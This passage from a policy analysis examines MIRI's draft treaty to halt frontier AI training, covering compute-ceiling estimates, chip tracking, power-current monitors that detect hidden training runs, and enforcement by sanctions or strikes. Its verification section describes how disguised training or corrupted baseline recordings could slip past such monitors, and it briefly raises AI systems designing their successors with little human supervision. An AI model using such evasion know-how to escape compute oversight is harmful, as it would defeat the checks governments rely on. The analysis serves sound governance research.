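*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. The last two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow. The researchers treated better methods as if they enlarged *N* and *D* by a constant percentage each year, then fitted those percentages to published results. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also gives two similar figures, a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about fourfold a year and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling prices of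 openly available models.

Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score *S* and related it to training compute *F*:

*S* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year and *k* averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

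Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, got much higher numbers a month after publishing it. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he tracked the smallest training run that had reached each of a series of capability levels. The median improvement was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from two to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews these and other studies and estimates about tenfold, with an 80% interval from two to 50.

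The choice of estimate makes an enormous difference to the ceiling:

| Source | Annual fall in compute needed | Ceiling after five years (FLOP) | Time until 16 chips become one |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 4 × 10²¹ | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 × 10²⁰ | 19 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 14 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 12 months |
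| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 8 months |

The figures at the bottom of the third column shouldn't be taken literally. An H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations in about a second, and no one believes that a second of computing will be enough to train a model as good as today's by 2030. The fastest rates come from two or three years of data and may not last. Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about its own tenfold figure, which would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that.

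Part of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different stages of training. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Later studies include some of the gains from post-training, in which developers refine the model, for example by teaching it to reason at length before answering. Early reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests, according to Epoch AI.

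The data are also thin. Ho and colleagues could estimate *k* from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the families separately give improvements of four, five and 20 times a year. Scher's method depends on which model happens to reach a level first. Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, was the first to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that algorithms did not become ten times better in that week. The median is a better guide than the weighted average, because when Scher removed Grok 3 and another model that a critic had objected to, the median stayed at 16 while the average fell from 57 to 44.

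The studies also measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly others can reproduce a capability with less compute once someone has shown it. Distillation helps followers, so progress may be slower at the frontier, where nobody has a stronger model to learn from.

During a halt, developers under the cap could still learn from the powerful models already in use, so new models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might approach today's frontier quickly, at roughly Scher's rate. Beyond that frontier, they would have no stronger model to learn from, and the slower frontier rate would apply. Since no one has built superintelligence, the catch-up figures probably overstate how fast the cap would have to fall to prevent it. They are more relevant to capabilities that already exist, such as hacking.

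A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress, because some innovations help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the modern transformer design was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could then have come from applying two such innovations at ever larger scale, and a cap would stop that growth in scale. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this conclusion depends on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. A cap also wouldn't undo the gains developers have already made at 10²⁴ FLOP.

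The ceiling would have to fall even if the low estimates are right. At twofold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would drop to 3 × 10²² FLOP in five years and the chip allowance to one in four. If the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP was right in November 2025, then by October 2026 holding capability to the same level required a ceiling of about 4 × 10²³ at the threefold rate, or 1 × 10²³ at the tenfold rate.

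### Should governments lower the ceiling or stop the progress?

Yudkowsky would lower the cap as algorithms improve. This is simple and leaves researchers free to work on algorithms, but within a few years governments would have to control individual chips and then home computers.

Scher and colleagues therefore try to stop the progress itself by restricting research. The longer the halt lasts, the better the restrictions would have to work. If it lasts 20 years and the ceiling must never fall below 10²² FLOP, the point at which monitoring now starts, efficiency could improve by no more than 26% a year. To keep the chip allowance from falling below one H100 over the same period, the limit would be 15% a year. Developers now manage several hundred per cent, so a research ban that only halved the rate would not be enough.

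Sudden advances in algorithms are another reason for the restrictions because, unlike steady progress, they give officials no warning. The transformer, introduced in 2017, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt would require officials to lower the ceiling at once to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP and the chip allowance from 16 to two. Scher and colleagues think much better algorithms must be possible, because people learn from far less data than AI models do.

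The restrictions would cover research on general AI, chip design, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and methods for training across many small sites. Officials would also keep a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only those, so no one could legally use a secret discovery in a run large enough to matter today.

Data would be especially difficult to control. Epoch AI thinks better training data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and companies spend billions of dollars on such data. The draft allows regulation of how data is selected and generated. But good examples written for a medical or legal model may also improve a general model, and it's hard to see how officials could permit one use without the other.

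Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and say they include them only because a halt would fail without them. That is right for a halt lasting decades. A falling cap on training compute could delay superintelligence by two or three years without restrictions on research, but a 20-year halt would require controlling either research or ordinary computers, unless progress slows for some other reason.

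### Who could change the limits, and how fast?

Ordinarily, the treaty's technical body would revise the limits, subject to a veto by either government on the Executive Council. In an emergency, the head of the technical body, the Director-General, could immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. This process is fast enough for ordinary algorithmic progress, because the compute needed falls by only about 9% in 30 days at the threefold rate, and by less than a third even at the 60-fold rate. After a discovery like the transformer, the Director-General could cut the ceiling immediately, but every owner of three to 16 chips would then have an illegal cluster, and officials would need time to find these clusters.

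Scher and colleagues argue that the need for agreement protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also makes them harder to tighten. If efficiency keeps improving, a fixed ceiling becomes more permissive every month, so a government that wanted looser rules could get them by vetoing each reduction. An automatic annual cut that both governments had to agree to cancel would solve this, but the articles on thresholds don't include one. The draft relies on the research restrictions to make frequent cuts unnecessary.

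### Is compute the right thing to limit?

Critics point out that training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4 and performed about as well. The mismatch grows over time as newer models do more with less compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, used less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute but scored 66 on an index of ten tests, compared with 21.5 for GPT-4.

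This objection is strong against anyone who uses FLOP to rank models by risk, but a ban requires only that no model below the ceiling is dangerous. A ban would also block harmless models above the ceiling, and the draft reduces this problem by exempting uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly finds the compute thresholds in existing laws useful for picking out models that may be highly capable, but no substitute for rules on what happens after training. The ban's weakness is that its margin of safety depends on the algorithms available at the time. Scher and colleagues judged 10²⁴ FLOP safe for the algorithms of 2025.

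Post-training is a further difficulty because it can make a model much more capable with little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as a five- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. To address this, the draft separately limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP per run. That is strict for the largest models, since it is only 0.02% of the compute used to train Grok 4. But a technique that needs less compute would escape the limit, so the treaty would again depend on its restrictions on research. The draft also has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model.

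Developers can also improve results without more training, by spending more compute each time someone uses a model. The model may reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. The Chinese company Alibaba released two Qwen models about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth as much compute to train and did better on tests, but it used so many more tokens in its answers that it cost more to run. Alibaba had in effect moved some of the compute from training to use, where a training cap doesn't apply.

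*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra compute at the time of use could make training-compute thresholds ineffective, because it might make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. For now, many of the techniques stop benefiting from more compute after a certain point, though one published result showed improvement across a 10,000-fold increase. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for all models and a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from extra compute in use. MIRI's draft already applies the lower limit to every new model.

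A cap on training compute does much less to limit models that already exist. Their owners could keep running them in monitored facilities, with as much compute as they liked unless officials restricted the chips. The most dangerous AI during a halt might therefore be an old frontier model allowed to reason for a long time. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that governments must halt training before anyone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe in use or do much of the work of AI research. After that, governments would have to control use as well, with more invasive measures. In August 2025 the researchers thought it was not obvious that existing models could help much to create superintelligence, but that judgement becomes less reliable the longer governments wait.

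Training and use may also become harder to tell apart, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction may then stop being a reliable basis for rules. Developers already run existing models to produce training data for new ones, and the usual way of counting training compute leaves that work out. A regulator could include it, but would then need to know what every large user of an existing model did with its output.

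None of the limits would help much against a new kind of AI that needed few chips. Scher and colleagues define AI broadly for this reason, fearing that a ban on present methods alone would encourage researchers to look for others. They would extend the research restrictions to approaches such as brain-inspired AI if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but Epoch AI suspects that large gains without more compute are hard to discover, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. Officials can use past trends to decide how quickly to lower the ceiling for known methods, but not to predict when someone will find a method that needs too little compute for the ceiling to matter.

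## Could anyone tell whether the cap was being obeyed?

The United States and China would not trust each other to keep to the cap, so MIRI's draft relies on verification, the methods parties to an agreement use to check on one another. Officials would have to find the AI chips that already exist, track every new one, inspect the large clusters and check what their chips are doing. They would also have to police the ban on research, though research may leave no hardware to inspect. With enough access, officials could probably control the chips they know about. It would be much harder to show that nobody has hidden chips, and harder still to show that nobody is doing secret research.

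### Finding the chips that already exist

Under the draft, anyone who owns a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to report it. Scher and colleagues expect each government to compare these reports with several years of sales records, question the people who build and maintain data centres, and go after smugglers. Other governments would then check the results using satellites, electricity data, samples of the sales records and their own intelligence services.

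Officials would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the smallest within two years. This timetable conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility.

A voluntary register would be easier to negotiate, but Scher and colleagues expect some owners to stay off it. Even if everyone signed up, each government would suspect the other of holding chips back. New chips will soon far outnumber old ones, but monitoring only the new ones would not be enough, because a secret developer needs only enough unmonitored chips for one training run.

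*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site outsiders could find. The table gives its findings and how long each cluster would take to reach the draft's ceiling or match the size of Grok 4's training run. The times assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, following Scher and colleagues.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's run | Visible from outside? |
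|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | Yes, and difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.6 years | Usually, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years | No; it fits in a shipping container |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. This was one small study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that someone who worked at it could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

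A site too small for satellites to notice could exceed the compute cap in under two weeks. With present methods, the site would be far too slow to train a frontier model, but that would change as algorithms improved.

Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Many of these chips may sit in small commercial clusters, but a government that gathered 100,000 of them in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in two months.

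### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the specialized memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to its installation in a declared facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Governments would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

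Taiwan's diplomatic position complicates this, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China is also building its own chip supply chain. That would give inspectors more factories to watch, though advanced plants are too large and complex to hide easily. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking is technically feasible today, but they did not assess the legal, commercial and political obstacles, which could well be greater than the technical ones.

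If tracking works, a secret stock of chips can't grow. It also ages, since AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, although a determined owner could run them for longer. But better algorithms let the owner do more with each hidden chip.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Large data centres could stay where they are, with added inspectors and cameras. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues think officials must concentrate chips this way because today's chips lack the security features needed for reliable remote monitoring.

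At each site, officials would need to tell whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. They could watch in person or measure power use and network traffic. They could also make operators declare each job, then rerun some of the jobs themselves to check. Another option is to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so chips with slow connections can do little training.

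As a last resort, officials would order the chips switched off and check that they stayed off, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider chips in monitored facilities a manageable problem. But switching them off would interrupt the AI services that the draft is meant to preserve, so a halt would be far less disruptive if monitors could recognise forbidden training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested such a monitor on one Nvidia H200 chip. A sensor on the power supply recorded the electric current while the chip was doing something permitted, such as generating text or sitting idle. A statistical model learned the patterns in this current and raised an alarm when later readings didn't match them. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even though Kimpson had disguised some of the training in five ways. In a continuous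 test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

The monitor's accuracy depends on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left out one kind of permitted work entirely, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly during that work, so inspectors would know something was wrong. But if an operator corrupts the recordings, the monitor can miss forbidden training without any sign of failure. Kimpson recommends that inspectors be present when the recordings are made and regularly test the monitor with real training.

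These results may not carry over directly to a large data centre. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 4,000 times as many. If each chip at a 10,000-chip site had its own monitor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They might be able to ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off many monitors together, but Kimpson did not test this. An alarm also shows only that the work differs from what the operator declared, which may have an innocent explanation.

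Other researchers have trained classifiers on examples of permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp identified AI training with 97% accuracy from electric current, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using data from the chips. Some unfamiliar disguises cut detection to below 50%, although a further test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised it to at least 98%.

The tools are at very different stages:

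| Stage | Tools | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| In use now | Satellite images, sales records, inspectors, cameras | They can miss small hidden sites |
| In use for cloud security | Chips that prove which software they are running | A government holding the chip might defeat the protection |
| Prototype | Monitors that recognise training from a chip's current or activity data | Results from small tests may not hold for large clusters |
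| Proposal | A device that records all traffic between a cluster and the outside world | Researchers have only an outline design |
| Proposal | Cryptographic keys that several governments must use before a training run can start | No prototype exists |

Nvidia's H100 already has the cloud-security feature, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that it falls well short of protecting against a state with physical access to the chip. Scher and colleagues expect reliable on-chip controls to take another two to five years to develop, plus time to build or refit the chips. The traffic recorder comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Another idea, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to design chips that run models well but train them badly. Some existing chips specialised for running models are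 still too capable of training them for this to work.

Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of AI risk for the US government, told the podcast host Liron Shapira that no one could confidently confirm with present technology that China had stopped. That is fair for hidden sites, but at a declared site inspectors could already confirm a stop by checking that the power was off, if China let them in.

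### Policing the research ban

Inspectors from the United States and China would enforce the list of approved techniques by examining a developer's code and data before any monitored training run, and both sides would have to approve the run in writing. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. But a team could develop a new technique in smaller experiments without submitting anything, and inspectors would catch it only when someone tried to use it in a monitored run.

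Scher and colleagues would therefore watch people as well. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects and track their employment. Some organisations would have permanent auditors. Governments would promise not to punish whistleblowers, cancel contract terms that silenced them, and offer asylum to those from other countries. A government running a secret project would have every reason to punish whistleblowers anyway, so asylum abroad would probably protect them better than their own government's promise.

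The plan seems practical to Scher and colleagues because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They reach the lower figure by adding up the contributors named for six leading models, which gives 2,708, and allowing for companies that publish no such list. Their estimate for the top AI companies is about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to frontier work. Nobody seems to have made an independent count, but their own figures show how much the answer depends on whom they include:

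| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The contributor lists probably include some people who could not develop a new method themselves and leave out some who could. "Thousands" is a reasonable estimate of how many people now build frontier models. But the ban also covers new algorithms and chip designs, which many academics and hardware engineers could contribute to, so the conference figure is a better guide to how many people officials would need to watch. Interviewing all 70,000 once a year would take about 280 interviews every working day. Large governments could do that, but only with short interviews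 or a very large staff.

Even this group could gain members during a halt lasting decades, as students learn the same skills. If the AI models that stay in use can do part of the research, a secret team would also need fewer skilled people, and officials can't detect the models' work by counting researchers.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would notice a large secret project that used many researchers and chips. They are less confident about detecting a few people pursuing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers. The research ban could therefore stop organised, well-funded work much more reliably than a chance discovery. This is a serious weakness for a long halt, because one discovery could make the existing cap too high.

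### What inspectors learned from nuclear and chemical weapons

Continuous monitoring has worked at large scale before. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has tampered with equipment. But Scher and colleagues also cite undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea, where the agency relied on intelligence from governments. AI inspectors would probably depend on intelligence too, since cameras can watch only the places that officials know about.

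For suspected secret sites, MIRI's draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and each country could be inspected this way up to 20 times a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide are large enough to hold 100 H100-equivalents, and a secret cluster might not be in a known data centre. Twenty inspections could check good leads, but inspectors would still need other ways to find those leads.

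A greater weakness is that the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but the site would stay closed to inspectors. The draft could avoid this by denying the suspected country a vote.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an earlier dispute over the number of inspections. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans asked for seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it feared, rather than a scientific calculation. The two sides also had other disagreements,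 and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

MIRI's limit of 20 inspections is higher than either side's figure in the 1963 test-ban talks. No number of inspections can prove that a country has no secret chips, so governments would again have to decide how much doubt to accept. Opponents of the test ban pointed to a real technique for muffling underground explosions and argued that any chance of cheating made a ban unacceptable. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, some based on real defects and others made by people who oppose any agreement.

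Some features of AI training make it easier to check than this history might suggest. A large run uses a great deal of electricity for weeks or months, and nearly all the chips come from a few factories. Inspectors also have a chance to intervene before the dangerous model exists. But once training ends, someone can copy the model to another site, and destroying the original would achieve little. As Daley points out in War on the Rocks, a check that works only after training gives no useful warning.

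Inspections could also expose secrets. The chips that could train a forbidden model also serve ordinary businesses, and some belong to military or intelligence agencies, so inspectors who examined them closely could learn trade secrets or find weaknesses in a rival's defences. Daley fears a vicious circle in which a government restricts access to prevent spying, its rival becomes more suspicious and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI analysis could make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same monitoring data. As training came to need less compute, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, which would add to the pressure for access.

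Daley proposes monitoring systems that reveal only whether a country is complying, and that let the inspected country check what information leaves the site. Researchers have tried such systems on a few narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that they would work for a whole agreement between hostile states. The agreement Daley has in mind is weaker than MIRI's because governments would declare large training runs but could continue them. A ban would give governments more reason to cheat, and so more reason to demand intrusive checks on each other.

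Governments could test the methods together before they agree on any limit. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades doing this for nuclear explosions, and its work later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants much shorter rounds of testing for AI, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises, because the methods could be out of date long before such a long project ended.

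## What would enforcement by military force involve?

If inspectors found a forbidden data centre and its government refused to close it, the halt would depend on what other governments did next. Yudkowsky and MIRI's draft both ultimately provide for destroying the site. Shapira, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026), thinks people remember only one line of the TIME essay, the one about airstrikes.

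### What the TIME essay asks for

In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky imagines that intelligence agencies find a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster. He says governments should fear "a shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He treats building the cluster as enough to justify the attack, so a strike could come before anyone had trained a model there. The essay mentions no sanctions or other steps to try first.

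He says diplomats should state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. In his view, allied nuclear powers should also be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Some readers took this as a proposal to use nuclear weapons. Two days after the essay appeared, Yudkowsky replied that the airstrike would be conventional and that the risk he meant was nuclear retaliation by the target. He wanted to keep the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wrote, for example, that if the United States, Britain and China came to believe that a large Russian cluster might kill everyone, they would not let Russia finish it, even if they knew that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

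Yudkowsky accepted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and he called it extraordinary to threaten a country that had not signed. He thought such a threat was necessary because a plan that needed every country to join voluntarily would be impossible. He did not expect governments to adopt his proposal.

### The steps in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues put force at the end of a longer sequence:

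1. Export controls keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment away from countries outside the agreement.
2. A government that suspects another party of cheating notifies it. The other government must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
3. If doubts remain, the Executive Council can gather more information or call for a challenge inspection.
4. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force.
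5. Governments impose trade sanctions, restrict assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
6. As a last resort, they take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging AI development through cyberattacks, seizing chips and attacking hardware or facilities.

A country outside the agreement would face the export controls, sanctions and Protective Actions but could not use the dispute procedure.

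Under Article XII, which governs the last step, any party may act if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the draft's main prohibitions, or is about to. The target can be a state or a private group, inside or outside the agreement. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the government acting must spare civilians and essential services "wherever practical". It must also publicly explain which activities it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime, and it must stop once the threat is gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

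These rules are much more detailed than anything in the TIME essay, but they leave the attacking government much freedom. It needs no prior approval, because the Executive Council reviews each action only afterwards. It can also skip the earlier steps in an emergency, and governments could easily come to use that exception routinely, since a large cluster could pass the draft's training ceiling within hours. Scher and colleagues hope that governments will wait for a ruling but admit that no agreement can force them to.

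Requiring the council to approve attacks in advance would prevent some reckless ones, but if the council decided by consensus, the United States or China could block an attack on itself or an ally. The draft avoids this problem by not requiring approval. Read literally, though, Article XII lets China bomb an American cluster, or the United States a Chinese one, and the country under attack would already have promised not to treat this as a provocation. Neither seems likely to keep that promise.

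### Why the threat has to be believed

Scher and colleagues say explicitly that force may be used, which treaties often leave unstated, because they want the threat to prevent violations. A government has little reason to build an expensive data centre if it expects to lose it, so nobody has to attack. But if it doubts the threat, it may build one to find out whether the other governments would attack, and they must then choose between a war and the collapse of the agreement.

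A simple calculation shows how credible the threat has to be. Suppose a government would gain *G* from an undisturbed data centre and lose *L* if others attacked it, and that it expects an attack with probability *p*. Building is worthwhile for it if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. The threat therefore deters it only if

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

To be deterred, a government that could gain as much as it could lose must think an attack more likely than not. If the gain is nine times the loss, it must be at least 90% sure of an attack. The threat is therefore least effective against a government that thinks superintelligence would be both safe and decisive. Adding sanctions to the attack would strengthen the threat by raising the loss.

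A threat may also fail because the target doesn't understand it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from April 2026, Yudkowsky cites a theory that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook the polite wording of Britain's warnings for weakness. Yudkowsky thinks a similar misunderstanding preceded Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He therefore wants the threat to be blunt and public.

Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks the United States and China should say that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because doing so would end badly for it.

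A clear warning can prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't ensure that the governments issuing it will act. North Korea might understand the warning and still expect its nuclear weapons to deter them. Whether it would be right depends on how much those governments feared the data centre. Governments that put the risk of extinction near 99% would have an obvious reason to carry out the threat, but those that put it at 10% might not, and North Korea could guess this.

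### Deterrence without a treaty

Rival powers will threaten each other's AI projects even if they never sign an agreement, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. A state that built superintelligence first might use it to dominate the others, or might lose control of it and endanger them all. Either prospect gives its rivals a reason to stop it. They would launch cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and power supply, according to Delaney's summary of the forecast in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*.

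Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM differs from a treaty in several ways:

| | MIRI's draft | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement needed | At least between the United States and China | None |
| Where the limit lies | Published limits on FLOP, chips and research | Wherever a rival becomes frightened enough to act |
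| How states check | Inspections and intelligence | Intelligence |
| Who threatens whom | The parties threaten any violator | Rivals threaten one another |

MAIM doesn't require hostile governments to trust each other or agree on a treaty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM would slow both sides down, whereas a state that tries to stay ahead speeds up its own work. But rivals would have to act in time, and critics doubt they would. Delaney, Wildeford and David Abecassis (who co-wrote MIRI's draft) argue that powerful states may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival.

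In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they expect national security officials to understand the stakes, especially once a state lets AI systems design their own successors with little human supervision. Even that state's allies would then be alarmed, because a loss of control would threaten them too. This is plausible once everyone can see that a project has reached that stage, but less convincing for the years before, when an attack would be most useful.

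Governments would also have to know when to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies an assumption behind Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal, that AI progress will reach some level that others can detect early enough to step in and prevent smarter-than-human AI. MAIM relies on the same assumption but provides no common definition of that level, so one government might attack a project that another considers ordinary business.

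MAIM also depends on states having an option milder than missile strikes. If a rival covertly sabotages a training run, the target state can repair the damage without admitting that anything happened. But covert sabotage may stop working as AI improves surveillance and companies protect their systems better. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then rest only on the threat of ballistic attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. A treaty would face the same problem once sanctions had failed, but governments would at least know from its published limits what might provoke an attack.

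### What attacks on reactors achieved

Yudkowsky's precedent for striking a country outside an agreement is Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. The attack destroyed the reactor, and no wider war followed. Yudkowsky thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. But after the attack, Iraq turned to a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. The attack removed one route to a bomb but probably made Iraq's later work harder to detect.

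In 2007, Israel destroyed a building in Syria that international inspectors later judged was very likely a reactor. Syria did not retaliate or, as far as anyone knows, build another. This is the more encouraging example for supporters of enforcement. But Syria was weak and had relied on foreign help, which the leading AI powers would not need.

Scher and colleagues add more recent cases. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's enrichment centrifuges in 2010. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Those attacks did not settle the dispute, and Iran was at war again by March 2026. Together, the cases suggest that force can delay a determined government, but that the attackers may have to strike again.

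Destroying a cluster could cause a substantial delay if a treaty controlled the supply of new chips, because the owner would struggle to replace the ones lost. The attack would have to come before training ended, though, since the owner could keep copies of a finished model elsewhere.

Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the reactor strikes are very little evidence of how a nuclear-armed government would behave. Such a government could threaten its attackers with losses far greater than the value of any building, and might believe it had to respond to keep that threat credible. It could also mistake the start of a conventional attack for an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces, especially if the data centre stood near a military base.

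### What the attacks on data centres in 2026 show

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian ones. Days later, Ukraine hit another under construction for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around. The Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace.

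Iran had already attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf in March, when its drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes also cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites.

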